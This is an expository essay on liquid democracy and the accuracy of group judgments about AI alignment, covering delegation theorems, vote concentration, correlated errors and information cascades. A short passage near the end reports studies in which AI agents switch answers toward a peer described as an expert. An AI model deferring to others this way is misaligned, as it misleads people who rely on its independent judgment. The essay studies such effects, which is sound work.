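Suppose the report is equally likely to be accurate or misleading. The ordinary members ignore it and are right 60% of the time in either case. Ruth relies on it, so she is always right when it is accurate and right only 40% of the time when it is misleading, which averages to 70%. If every member delegates to whoever is better on average, Ruth casts all the votes and the group is right 70% of the time. Under direct voting, the group is right about 98% of the time with 101 members, and its accuracy approaches certainty as it grows. Delegation therefore violates the "do no harm" requirement, which says that in large groups it must be no less accurate than direct voting, up to a vanishing margin.

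That loss comes mainly from leaving the final vote to one person, not from correlation. A sole final voter who was right 70% of the time whatever the report said would produce the same result. Ruth's dependence on the report adds a risk that her average conceals. If the report is misleading, she is a worse judge than the members who delegated to her, and the group is right only 40% of the time. The model doesn't let members take their votes back. In a real liquid democracy they could, but only if they realised that the report was misleading, and someone who could tell would have had little reason to delegate to Ruth.

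The reverse case shows more clearly why averages are a poor guide. Half the members are steady judges who are right 60% of the time whatever the report says. The other half rely on the report, and are right 100% of the time if it is accurate and 30% if it is misleading, for an average of 65%. In a large group, direct voting succeeds if the report is accurate and fails if it is misleading, because then only 45% of votes are correct. If each person in the second half delegates to a different steady member, a large group is almost certain to be right. With 102 members, delegation raises the group's accuracy from about 57% to about 93%. The delegations all go to people who are less accurate on average, but they help because they replace votes that tend to be wrong together with votes whose errors mostly cancel out.

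Gilbert and colleagues' first remedy is to let people delegate only to someone who is better by a set margin in every case, so that a change in the news can't make the choice a mistake. Under some technical conditions, this keeps the guarantees proved earlier for delegates with a single, fixed competence. The remedy would have kept the votes away from Ruth and left the group at 98%. But it would also have prevented the useful delegations in the reverse case, because the steady members are worse judges than the others when the report is accurate. A looser rule allows a delegate who is much better in one case and only slightly worse in the other. This improves the expected accuracy of the votes, but it doesn't guarantee a better majority unless there is also a limit on how many votes one person can receive.

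All these rules assume that members know who would be better in each case, and Gilbert and colleagues leave open how members would find out. Members could still use a rough version of the first rule. Before delegating to Ruth, Ines could ask herself whether she would still trust Ruth's judgment over her own if the assumption Ruth relies on most turned out to be false.

### How AI experts cluster

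The evidence on whether AI experts share such assumptions is limited, but it suggests that many do. Field's two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, also differ over how soon anyone should build AGI. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale of agreement that we can always turn AIs off, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

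Respondents' opinions also varied with their familiarity with the safety literature. Of those who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Field thinks scepticism about the risks may come more from unfamiliarity with this literature than from rejecting its premises. But the influence could easily run the other way, since people who find an argument unconvincing seldom read more about it.

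He also tested whether reading changes minds by randomly giving respondents one of four texts. Three were warnings about technology by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was an ordinary news article. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shifts were too small to distinguish from chance. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of what years of reading might do, but the result suggests that giving everyone the same essay before a vote won't break up the clusters.

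Occupation explains less of the variation in answers than one might expect. The table shows average agreement on a scale of 1 to 5, and a rough estimate, calculated from Field's averages, of how much of that variation comes from differences between occupational groups.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Variation between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 20% |
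| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 10% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 9% |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1% |

Most of the differences come from the ten or so safety researchers, so the percentages could change a lot in a larger sample. Academics and people in industry gave similar answers on average, with plenty of disagreement within each group. Choosing one delegate from a university and another from a company therefore wouldn't guarantee two different ways of thinking. Field's categories are also too broad to show whether colleagues at the same laboratory think alike.

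How people reason may divide them more than where they work. Field compares his clusters with the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between "engineering" and "philosophy" approaches. The engineering approach starts from problems in existing systems and expects future problems to grow out of them. The philosophy approach reasons about the limits of very advanced systems and accepts thought experiments that seem implausible given today's systems. Either approach could be the shared framework in the example of the 101 members. If today's systems are a poor guide to much stronger ones, most people who take the engineering approach will be wrong for the same reason. Most people who take the philosophy approach will likewise share an error if their thought experiments leave out something important about how developers build AI.

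Clustered opinions don't prove that errors are correlated, and nobody can measure that correlation on alignment until the answer is known. There is better evidence from forecasts of AI progress, which human experts and superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated. Independent errors would have included overestimates too. Clarke suspects that his community's knowledge of AI timelines comes from about ten people. If he is right, a survey of a thousand of its members might contain fewer than ten independent opinions.

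### Outside experts and varied delegates

Correlation weakens the main argument against delegating. With independent judgments, the group's accuracy falls from 98% to about 75% when 90 of the 101 members delegate to the other 11. When everybody relies on the same framework, the same delegations don't reduce accuracy. The group is right 70.0% of the time when all 101 members vote and 71.5% of the time when only the 11 do, because the other 90 votes add almost no information.

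An outside expert can then be more accurate than the whole crowd. Somebody who doesn't use the framework and is right 75% of the time would beat the 101 members, or any larger group like them. Strnad gives a more extreme example, in which 3,000 voters are each right 52.5% of the time and one better-informed person is right 73.1% of the time. If the 3,000 judge independently, their majority is right 99.7% of the time, and adding the expert hardly helps. If they all rely on the same internet post, they count as one voter, and the group should follow the expert. A group that gives each of them the weight of an independent voter will be right only 52.5% of the time, because eleven such voters are enough to outvote the expert. Strnad concludes that the ideal system would weight independent pieces of information, not people. No real group could list all its members' information, but it can at least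 check whether several of them cite the same source.

In the example of the 101 members, choosing delegates who do better than ordinary members when the shared framework is unsound also helps more than choosing delegates who apply it expertly. If the group finds 11 delegates who are right 95% of the time when the framework is sound but still only 30% when it isn't, the group will be right about 72% of the time. If it finds 11 who are no better than ordinary members when the framework is sound, but are right 55% of the time when it isn't, the group will be right about 88% of the time. Unfortunately, the first kind of delegate is easier to recognise, because they give the most polished version of what everybody already believes, while the second kind will often seem wrong to the people who need them.

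Finally, when opinions are correlated, choosing final voters with different frameworks can make the group more accurate. Suppose each final voter is right exactly when their framework is sound, and each framework independently has a 70% chance of being sound. A majority of three equally weighted final voters is right 70% of the time if they share a framework and 78% of the time if their frameworks all differ. Adding a less accurate voter can even help more than adding a more accurate one. If two final voters have different frameworks, a third who shares one of them leaves the group at 70%, but a third who is right only 60% of the time, independently of the other two, raises it to 74%. Similarly, three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasters, while three with a correlation of 0.1 are about as informative as 2.5.

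*The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries*, a computer simulation from the Computational Model Library, similarly supports the idea that diverse juries can do better when different subgroups have different information. This is partly because their members spend less time on evidence that everyone already has. If one subgroup holds particularly strong evidence, the jury may need some members of that subgroup to reach the right verdict.

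The relative sizes of the schools of thought also matter. Suppose 71 of the 101 members belong to one school and 15 to each of two others, with the same probabilities as before, and each school's framework is sound or unsound independently of the others. Under direct voting, the largest school nearly always decides, and the group is right about 72% of the time. If each school instead votes internally and then casts a single vote, the group is right about 79% of the time. According to Pivato, Guillermo Owen argued in 1986 for this kind of indirect voting in groups whose members' votes are correlated within subgroups. But somebody has to decide what counts as a school, and a faction could gain votes by splitting in two.

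Delegation doesn't produce this balance by itself. If members delegate to people from their own school, each school keeps the same total weight, and the largest still decides. Ines can help by checking who already holds the other members' votes. If Ruth and two of her close colleagues hold most of them, Ines will probably do more good by delegating to a competent person from another school, even if she thinks Ruth is the better judge.

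## How votes concentrate on a few people

Even if nobody's opinions are correlated, Ines has a reason to check how many votes Ruth already holds. Delegating to a better judge makes the average vote more accurate. But once one person holds enough votes, the other members can't outvote that person's mistakes, and the group's decision may become less accurate.

### More accurate votes, less accurate decisions

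*When is Liquid Democracy Possible?* (Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a star-shaped network. The person at the centre is right 80% of the time. Everyone else is right two-thirds of the time and can delegate only to the centre. A large group that votes directly is almost certain to be right. If everyone delegates to the centre, the average vote is more accurate, but the group is right only 80% of the time, however many members it has.

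Much less delegation can do nearly as much damage. Suppose that in the group of 101, Ruth is right 80% of the time, each other member is right 60% of the time, and everyone judges independently. The table shows what happens as more members delegate to her.

| Ruth's weight | Average accuracy of a vote | Effective number of final voters | Group is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.2% | 101 | 98.1% |
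| 3 | 60.6% | 95 | 98.3% |
| 11 | 62.2% | 48 | 95.4% |
| 21 | 64.2% | 20 | 85.7% |
| 41 | 68.1% | 5.9 | 80.0% |
| 101 | 80.0% | 1 | 80.0% |

With 41 votes, Ruth is a super-voter, a final voter with enough votes to decide many outcomes alone. If she is wrong, the correct side needs 51 of the other 60 votes and can expect about 36, so she effectively decides by herself. If she had 11 votes instead, the others would need 51 correct votes out of 90, could expect 54, and would overrule her mistakes about 78% of the time.

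The average vote becomes more accurate in every row, but the number of correct votes also becomes less predictable. When Ruth holds 41 votes, the expected number of correct votes rises from 61 to 69, but the standard deviation rises from about 5 to about 17. The group needs 51 correct votes, which is now about one standard deviation below the expected number instead of two.

The effective number of final voters measures this loss of averaging. For a group of n members, it is

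n² / Σw²

where w is each final voter's weight and Σw² is the sum of the squared weights. If everyone votes directly, the result is n. If one person holds every vote, it is 1. When Ruth holds 11 votes and 90 people hold one each, it is 101² / (11² + 90), or about 48. Li and Pournaras (2026), in *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, use the same measure under the name "effective number of delegates". It assumes independent judgments, so it is a different quantity from the effective number of correlated opinions. It can also make a group look safer than it is. At a weight of 41, the figure of 5.9 suggests a small committee, although Ruth decides practically every vote.

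### Delegating without seeing the whole network

Every delegator in the star chose a better judge, and none could see that everyone else was doing the same. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021) asked in *Liquid Democracy* whether a delegation rule could prevent this concentration of votes without anyone coordinating the members.

In the model, one of two answers is correct, people judge independently, and each member knows only some of the others. Members may delegate only to acquaintances who are more competent by at least a fixed margin. In one example, the margin is 15 percentage points, and Alice is right 60% of the time. She may delegate to Bob, who is right 80% of the time, or Carla, who is right 90%, but not to Evelyn, who is right 70%. Alice knows that Bob and Carla qualify, but not which of them is better. A local rule uses only information about which acquaintances qualify. It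 might have everyone delegate to a random qualifying acquaintance, or do so only when most of their acquaintances don't qualify.

Kahng and colleagues set two requirements for a delegation rule, do no harm and positive gain. Positive gain means that for every large enough group size, there is some group in which the rule beats direct voting by at least a fixed amount. Direct voting is the baseline, so it meets the first requirement but not the second. They prove that no local rule can meet both. For any local rule that produces a gain somewhere, they construct another network in which the rule gives a few people so many votes that the group fails whenever those people are wrong, although direct voting would very likely have succeeded.

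The model assumes that nobody ever delegates to a worse judge, which favors delegation and so makes the negative result stronger. But the theorem proves only that a harmful network exists for each rule, not that such networks are common. Chatterjee and colleagues found several kinds of network in which delegating to a random better acquaintance does no harm and can improve decisions, including networks in which everyone knows everyone and networks in which nobody has very many acquaintances. One of their conditions for doing no harm is that the number of delegations stays well below the square root of the group's size, provided nobody is almost always right or almost always wrong. A direct vote among 10,000 such people typically varies by up to about 50 votes by chance alone, so changing a few votes will seldom change the result.

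They conclude that liquid democracy works best where people don't differ too much in how many connections they have. This is discouraging for votes about AI risk. Many people who know no alignment researcher personally have still heard of the same few famous ones, so their delegations could easily form something close to a star, with most votes going to those few.

### Worst cases and a reply

Caragiannis and Micha (2019), in *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy*, object to the assumption that people delegate to better judges. Someone who is right only 10% of the time is, in effect, 90% confident of the wrong answer. To that person, a colleague who is right 70% of the time looks badly misinformed. Caragiannis and Micha therefore assume that people delegate to someone more accurate than themselves if they tend to be right, and to someone less accurate if they tend to be wrong.

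Under this assumption, they prove that every local rule can do far worse than the better of two simple alternatives, direct voting and delegating every vote to one person. The loss in accuracy can come arbitrarily close to 50 percentage points minus the margin by which a delegate must be better than the voter who delegates. Their proof uses a network with a guru, followers who can delegate only to the guru, and partisans who always vote the same way and have no contact with the others.

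A version with 101 people shows the followers' problem. It has one guru who is right 70% of the time, 40 followers who are each right 60% of the time, and 60 partisans.

| Partisans on the correct side | No followers delegate | Half of them delegate | All of them delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 of 60 | 99% | 70% | 70% |
| 11 of 60 | about 0% | about 0% | 70% |

If 33 partisans support the correct answer, the followers should cast their own votes. If only 11 do, the correct side needs almost all the votes of the followers and the guru to win, so all the followers should delegate. The followers see the same thing in both cases, a guru who is somewhat better than they are. If half of them delegate, the group gets the worse result both times.

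Caragiannis and Micha also show that delegating to a slightly worse judge can help. In one of their examples, just under half of the group is always wrong, so the correct side wins only if everyone else is right. In a group of 101, that means 51 people must all be right. Suppose 50 of them are right 99% of the time and the other is right 98% of the time. If they vote separately, the group is right about 59% of the time. If the 50 all delegate to the slightly worse judge, the group is right 98% of the time.

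Their third result is that finding the best set of delegations is computationally hard, even for a planner who can see the whole network and everyone's competence. This means that no known method is fast in every case. Coming within a substantial fixed margin of the best possible accuracy is also hard. Caragiannis and Micha ask why voters acting independently should succeed at something so difficult to coordinate.

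Butterworth and Booth (2023), in *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*, reply that these results have little practical relevance. They argue that people delegate mainly because of trust and reputation, usually before they know the question, so they can't be choosing delegates to confirm a wrong answer they already hold. Their estimate that about 99% of delegations fall outside the critics' assumption is a guess extrapolated from one political party's records. Their argument is stronger than the estimate, but it applies poorly to AI risk. Most people who would vote on the difficulty of alignment already lean one way, and someone who thinks the danger is science fiction is unlikely to trust a safety researcher's judgment about it.

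Butterworth and Booth are more convincing about the unusual networks, which they expect to form only small parts of a large system. They also point out that delegation can be useful without being optimal if it does better than the system it replaces, and a foundation needs no more than that. However, their defence repeatedly assumes "sensible constraints" that spread voting power among many final voters, so they accept that concentration needs a remedy. They also expect voters to drop delegates who turn out to be wrong, but voters can't do this when the answer stays unknown.

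### When weights stay small

*Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) studies how much votes would typically concentrate, rather than how much they could in the worst case. In its three models, competence varies continuously, anyone can delegate to anyone, and who delegates to whom is partly random. The limits in the last column hold with a probability that approaches 1 as the group grows.

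| Model | Who delegates | Whom they choose | Largest weight among n members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward delegation | Everyone is equally likely to | A random member who is more competent | At most n^δ, for some δ below 1 |
| Confidence-based delegation | Less competent members are more likely to | Any member at random | At most a multiple of log n |
| General continuous delegation | Everyone is equally likely to | Anyone, but better judges are more likely choices | At most a multiple of log n |

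Upward delegation, in which members delegate only to people more competent than themselves, produces the largest weights. In this process, members join one at a time, from the most competent to the least. Each new member either votes or delegates to a random existing member, and the delegated vote passes to that person's final voter. A final voter who holds 20 votes is therefore twice as likely to gain the next one as a final voter who holds 10. Larger weights tend to grow faster, but new final voters keep appearing, so even the largest weight's share of the votes shrinks toward zero as the group grows.

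That share can shrink very slowly. According to a formula in the proof, if half the members delegate, the most competent member can expect about 11 votes in a group of 101 and about 1,100 in a group of a million. If 90% delegate, the same person can expect about 66 votes out of 101, a majority, and about 260,000 out of a million. The theorem covers both cases, but a foundation with 101 voters, most of whom want to delegate, can take little reassurance from it.

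Weights stay much smaller in the other two models. If half the members delegate and choose at random, each person attracts on average half a vote directly, a quarter through somebody else, an eighth through two other people, and so on. With the person's own vote, the average total is 2. A few people attract more by luck, but long chains are rare, so the largest weight grows no faster than roughly the logarithm of the group's size. That logarithm only triples when the group grows from a hundred to a million. The argument also holds when people prefer better judges, as long as the strength of that preference has a limit that doesn't rise with the group's size. For example, the best judge might be at most five times as likely to be chosen as the worst.

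Do no harm then follows from two facts. First, when even the largest weight is a tiny share of the total, individual mistakes mostly cancel out, so the number of correct votes is almost certainly close to its average. Second, delegation raises that average by a fixed share of the group in all three models. This happens even in the confidence-based model, where people pick delegates blindly, because votes end up with people who were confident enough to keep their own, and those people are better judges on average. So if a large group would almost certainly be right under direct voting, it will almost certainly be right with delegation too. Delegation can also lift the members' average competence from slightly below one half to above it, making a large group almost certain to be right when it would almost certainly have been wrong under direct voting.

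All of this is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which depends on a network that steers votes towards a few people. In the models of Berinsky and colleagues, members can choose anybody, and the chance of being chosen depends on competence, not on fame or on the number of delegations someone already has. If three in ten members always chose the same well-known researcher, her share of the votes would not shrink as the group grew, and the guarantee would no longer apply. In the team's experiments, people behaved more as the last two models assume than as the first does, but the participants were groups such as classes and company workshops, not a field with international celebrities.

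Berinsky and colleagues also assume that people vote independently, which they admit is "not a realistic assumption". Their argument fails when everyone relies on the same framework, however small the weights are. Moderate concentration also does less harm when opinions are correlated. If any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the 101 members are equivalent to 4.8 independent opinions under direct voting, 4.6 when Ruth holds 11 votes, and 3.0 when she holds 41. A foundation whose members have all read the same few papers therefore loses little by letting Ruth hold 11 votes, but still has good reason to stop her from holding 41.

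### Caps and backup choices

The most direct remedy is to cap each person's weight. Kahng and colleagues design a procedure called Greedy Cap, in which a central system limits how many votes anyone can receive. Under mild assumptions about competence, it achieves a positive gain and does no harm. Berinsky and colleagues note that this guarantee requires the cap to grow more slowly than the square root of log n, which is about 2.1 for 101 members and 3.7 for a million. The proof therefore covers only very tight caps, but a real group could probably use a looser one. In the example with Ruth, a weight of 3 did slightly better than direct voting, and a weight of 11 did worse by less than three percentage points.

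A cap wastes expertise when one person is much better than the rest. In the earlier committee of five, where Ruth was right 90% of the time, a cap of two votes would have lowered the group's accuracy from 90% to 86.4%. Somebody also has to monitor the delegations and turn away any above the cap, and the people turned away must find another delegate or vote without having studied the question. Ruth could get around the limit by sending them to colleagues who always vote as she does. Her judgment would then still decide the outcome, even though the records would show several delegates with modest weights.

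Members could instead name several people they trust. In a 2018 proposal by Gölz and others, summarised by Kahng and colleagues, a central procedure then picks one of the named delegates for each member so that the largest weight is as small as possible. In the model behind the proposal, allowing more than one name greatly reduces the expected largest weight, roughly to the logarithm of the logarithm of what it would otherwise be.

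If the 40 people who delegated to Ruth had each named the same four delegates, including her, and the procedure had given each delegate ten of their votes, each of the four would vote with a weight of 11. The effective number of final voters would rise from 5.9 to about 19. If all four are right 80% of the time, the group's accuracy would rise from 80% to about 96.5%. Even if the three new delegates are no better than ordinary members, accuracy would rise to about 87%. Dividing each vote into quarters would produce the same weights without a central procedure to assign whole votes.

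Most members will find it harder to name four good judges of alignment than one, and with whole votes they won't know in advance which of the four will cast their vote. The 2018 proposal is also designed only to reduce the largest weight and doesn't address whether the group decides correctly.

### Votes that lose weight along a chain

Under viscous democracy, which Boldi and colleagues introduced in 2011, a vote loses some of its weight each time someone passes it on. If a vote keeps 80% of its weight at each step, Tomas's vote counts for 0.8 when it reaches Ruth, and Ines's vote, which goes through Tomas, counts for 0.64. Including her own vote, Ruth has a weight of 2.44 instead of 3. The reasoning is that Ines knows Tomas but may know nothing about Ruth, so her vote is weaker evidence of Ruth's judgment.

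*Optimizing Viscous Democracy* (Armstrong, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon, 2024) shows that decay, which reduces a vote's weight each time it is delegated, can help or hurt accuracy. In one example, a voter at the end of a long chain has five votes, and two others have two votes each. The first is right 90% of the time and the other two 80% of the time. Without decay, the first decides alone, and the group is right 90% of the time. If a vote keeps less than about 85% of its weight at each step, the other two can together outvote the first, and accuracy rises to 92.8%. But if those two were right only 60% of the time, the same decay would lower accuracy to about 79%.

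In simulations with 100 voters, Armstrong and colleagues found that strong decay usually helped when members were right more than half the time on average. The best setting often kept half of a vote's weight or less at each step, and they report improvements of up to 10 to 20%. When members were right less than half the time on average, the best choice was usually no decay. A group judging alignment can't tell which case it is in. The researchers also used the right answer to choose the best setting, which no real group could do.

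Decay depends on the length of a delegation chain, not on how many votes one person holds, so it does little when everyone delegates directly to the same person. In the example where 40 members delegate to Ruth, halving their votes reduces her weight from 41 to 21, but the group is still right only about 82% of the time. Keeping only a fifth of each vote raises that to about 93%, mostly because the delegators then have hardly any say. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that viscous democracy departs from one person, one vote, and recommend it for tasks such as group predictions rather than for decisions that require equality between voters. A forecast about alignment might qualify, but members who delegate out of modesty may object to losing most of their vote.

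### Backups for absent delegates

Concentration also makes a group depend on a few people to vote. If Ruth holds 41 votes and misses the deadline, the group loses all 41. Li and Pournaras propose that each member rank several delegates and add a fallback ballot, which counts only if none of those delegates can vote. The system also uses these backup choices to break cycles of delegation. Members submit their rankings and ballots in encrypted form, and nobody can see who delegated to whom until voting closes.

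They tested the design in simulations based on a budgeting vote in the Swiss town of Aarau, where the less expert half of 222 residents delegated their votes. When the 30% of delegates with the most votes failed to take part, a system with one delegate per person lost 30.2% of all votes. Ranked backups reduced the loss to 20.8%, and fallback ballots reduced it to 2.7%. With a complete set of fallback ballots, only the absent delegates' own votes can be lost, so simulations based on twenty other city elections had to give nearly the same result.

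The simulations provide much weaker evidence about accuracy, which Li and Pournaras define as agreement with the result if everyone had voted directly. That definition is reasonable for dividing a town's budget among projects, but it can't show whether delegation helps a group find a true answer, because it counts every departure from direct voting as an error. Fallback ballots also require delegators to make the judgment they wanted to avoid. If Ines hasn't studied alignment, her fallback may be close to a guess, and the group might do better if she abstained.

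Secrecy during the vote is meant to stop people from choosing delegates because they are already popular. In another simulation, with 150 voters and chains of delegation, secret voting left about ten effective delegates, the largest with 24% of the voting power. When voters could see one another's choices and strongly preferred popular delegates, one person ended up with nearly all the voting power. Li and Pournaras had to assume how strong that preference was, since no experiment has measured it for delegation. But if Ines can't see the delegations until voting closes, she also can't find out that Ruth already holds 40 votes and give hers to someone else.

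## Herding before and during delegation

The secret delegation that Li and Pournaras propose keeps members from favouring whoever is already popular, but members can still copy one another in other ways. Long before a vote opens, Ruth may have taken her view of alignment from Omar, and a dozen members may have taken theirs from a talk by Ruth. Economists call this herding, and they have studied why even careful people do it since the early 1990s.

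### How a cascade starts

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) that sensible people can make the same mistake by copying one another, even when nobody gains by conforming. In their model, people take turns choosing between two options. Each person has a private signal, which is evidence that points to the right option with a fixed probability. They can see what earlier people chose, but not their signals.

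Suppose the foundation's 101 members vote aloud, one after another, on whether current alignment methods will be enough. Both answers start out equally likely, and each member's signal is right 60% of the time.

1. Ines votes first and follows her signal.
2. Tomas can work out Ines's signal from her vote. If his own signal agrees with it, he votes as she did. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.
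3. Lena votes third. If Ines and Tomas disagreed, their votes cancel out and Lena follows her own signal, as Ines did. If they agreed, she copies them whatever her signal is. Their two votes multiply the odds of that answer by about 1.7, and a contrary signal would divide them by only 1.5.
4. If Lena copied, Omar learns nothing from her vote, because she would have cast it in any case. He faces the same choice as she did and copies too, and so does everyone after him.

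This is an information cascade, a run of people who copy earlier choices and so add no information. Ines is right 60% of the time, and when she is right Tomas joins her 80% of the time, so both are right 48% of the time. Both are wrong 28% of the time, and in the remaining 24% they split and the process starts again with the next two voters. The cascade is therefore right with probability 48/(48 + 28), or about 63%. If each signal is right with probability p, the cascade is right with probability p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

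| Each signal is right | Cascade is right | Majority of 101 independent votes is right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 84% |
| 60% | 63% | 98% |
| 70% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 86% | over 99.9% |

Cascades also start quickly. When signals are right 60% of the time, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten votes is below one in a thousand. Even if all 101 members vote the same way, their votes justify only about 63% confidence in the answer. One new public report, no more reliable than a single member's signal, can therefore be enough to make the next voter rely on their own evidence again.

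*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) points out that a group can do worse when a slightly better judge speaks first. If Ruth's signal is right 61% of the time and she votes first, Tomas copies her even if his own signal disagrees, instead of tossing a coin. Everyone else copies her too, so the group is right 61% of the time instead of 63%. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from least to most senior, which kept the most respected judges from swaying the others. It would also help if everyone whose own signal exactly cancels out what the earlier votes reveal followed that signal instead of tossing a coin. The cascade would then be right 69% of the time.

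Yes-or-no votes are especially prone to cascades because they reveal so little of what each voter knows. If each member stated an exact probability, someone with a contrary signal would give a lower figure than someone whose signal agreed, and later members could recover every signal from the numbers. A poll that asks for percentages is therefore safer than a roll-call vote, provided that people can work out the signals behind the figures they see.

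### Experts, delegators and delegates

In a liquid democracy, some of the copying happens among experts before anyone votes. *Emergence of opinion leaders in reference networks* describes research suggesting that less experienced financial analysts follow "lead analysts", who publish their earnings forecasts earlier. Alignment researchers have similar reasons to rely on whoever has already thought a problem through. No voting rule can undo this copying, and a member who divides their trust among three delegates may still be relying on a single opinion.

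Members can also copy one another's choice of delegate. Li and Pournaras model this by multiplying a delegate's appeal to each member by (1 + c)^h, where c is the number of people who have already chosen that delegate and h is the strength of herding. If h is 0, members ignore popularity. If h is 1, a delegate nine people have chosen is ten times as attractive as an equally suitable one nobody has chosen.

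Suppose 90 members choose in turn between Ruth and Lena, who are equally good. If they ignore popularity, each delegate gets about 45 votes, and a split as uneven as three to one practically never happens. If h is 1, every split from 0–90 to 90–0 is equally likely. About half the time, one delegate gets at least three quarters of the votes, and luck in the first few choices decides which one.

Li and Pournaras have no measurement of h for delegation, so they look to other networks. The exponent is 0.95 for citation networks, 1.05 for the Internet and about 0.8 for collaboration networks. These figures may overstate copying, since a good paper also attracts citations on its merits. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018), in which Gölz and others propose letting members name several delegates, suggests that members' attraction to popular delegates may explain super-voters on real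 platforms. Its proof that naming several delegates keeps delegates' voting weights small assumes that members ignore popularity, so herding weakens the case for that remedy.

Finally, delegates can copy one another when they cast their votes. Eleven final voters with equal weights, each right 60% of the time, produce a correct majority about 75% of the time if they vote simultaneously. If the delegations stay the same but the voters vote in turn and in public, a cascade can start, and the figure falls to 63%.

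### What people do when they see others' estimates

The cascade model assumes perfect reasoning, so it can't show how much harm social influence does in practice. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested the effect of social influence on 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. Between estimates they saw nothing, the group's average, or everyone's answers. They were paid only for how close their estimates were to the truth.

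When participants saw other people's answers, their estimates became much less spread out, but the error of the group's combined estimate did not fall significantly. The answers also shifted so that the true value lay nearer the edge of their range, which would have made the range more misleading to an outsider. Participants still became more confident. This rise in confidence is the most worrying result for alignment, where nobody can look up the answer afterwards and agreement is often the only sign of success a group gets.

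The individual students must still have improved on average. The average squared error of individuals equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of their estimates. Say the true value is 50 and two people guess 30 and 90, for a mean of 60. If they talk and move to 55 and 65, each is much closer to the truth, but their mean is still 60. The conversation helps anyone who must act on their own estimate, but not someone who only wants the average.

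Social influence can also make a group's average estimate more accurate. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) recruited 1,360 people online for tasks such as guessing the number of sweets in a jar. Some worked alone, and the others worked in networks of 40. In the decentralised networks everyone had the same number of contacts, while in the centralised ones one randomly chosen person had far more contacts than anyone else. People in the networks made an estimate, then twice saw the average of their contacts' estimates and revised their own.

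In decentralised networks, the error of the group's mean fell by about 10%. Participants whose first estimates were accurate changed them less, so they pulled the others towards the truth. *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* found the same pattern among clinicians who shared diagnostic estimates in networks of equals. In centralised networks, the error fell by 43% when the central person's first estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away.

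The good result requires accurate people to be the stubborn ones. That is plausible when people guess the number of sweets in a jar, because they have some sense of how well they count. On alignment, stubbornness may reflect temperament or reputation more than accuracy. The result also depends on the social network. *The functional aspects of selective exposure for collective decision-making under social influence* notes that real social networks tend to have a few highly influential members, who often become more central as the network grows. Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation*, warn that a group loses accuracy when a few influential people drive the result. They treat choosing how much to trust oneself as a game, since each member's best choice depends on what the others choose.

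A central figure can sometimes help, however. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Centralised influence tended to do better when first estimates had a long tail of very high values, and decentralised influence did better when they were spread evenly around the middle. With a long tail, a few absurd guesses distort the plain average, and a randomly chosen central person is unlikely to have made one of them. Forecasts of the year AGI will arrive could have such a tail. The argument for a central figure is weaker for probabilities, because they can't exceed 100%, which limits how far any one answer can distort the average. The argument also depends on choosing the central person at random, which doesn't happen when people become central through fame.

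### Forecasters who could not see the consensus

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied a setting closer to professional forecasting than questions about sweets or murder statistics. On the website Estimize, analysts, students and others forecast company earnings, and they could normally see the site's current consensus and one another's forecasts. In 2015 the researchers hid both from randomly selected users for randomly selected companies. They paired each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by another user who could see both.

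Individually, the blind forecasts were slightly less accurate. But their average was closer to the actual earnings for 62 of the 103 announcements, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. In a pilot covering 13 announcements, blind users could see the hidden information right after forecasting and then revise. The average of their original forecasts clearly beat the average of their revised ones ten times and lost twice. These results convinced Estimize to hide the consensus from everyone in November 2015.

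This is the best evidence here for groups like the foundation, because the forecasters had knowledge of their own to contribute. The advantage was modest, about six wins in ten, and even blind users could see Wall Street's consensus. Da and Huang also found that the most influential users, such as those whose forecasts others viewed most, were no more accurate than the rest. When these users were too optimistic, later forecasters tended to carry the error into the final consensus.

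A foundation that consults several AI models can run into the same problem if the models see one another's answers. In *Herd Behavior* (2025), AI agents answered multiple-choice questions and then saw a peer's answer. They switched answers more often when the experimenters described the peer as an expert in the subject. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) criticises a similar herding experiment for stating the consensus in the agents' instructions, for example by telling them that ten others chose B. Agents that have to discover the consensus in conversation may behave differently. Asking each model separately avoids the problem either way.

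### One estimate counted six times

Suppose ten people answer a survey about the chance that current alignment methods will be enough. Ruth has studied the question and says 70%. Five others, who follow her work and have no view of their own, also say 70%. The remaining four have each thought about it independently and say 20%, 30%, 30% and 40%.

| What the group counts | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
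| All ten answers | 54% | 70% |
| Each separate judgment once | 38% | 30% |

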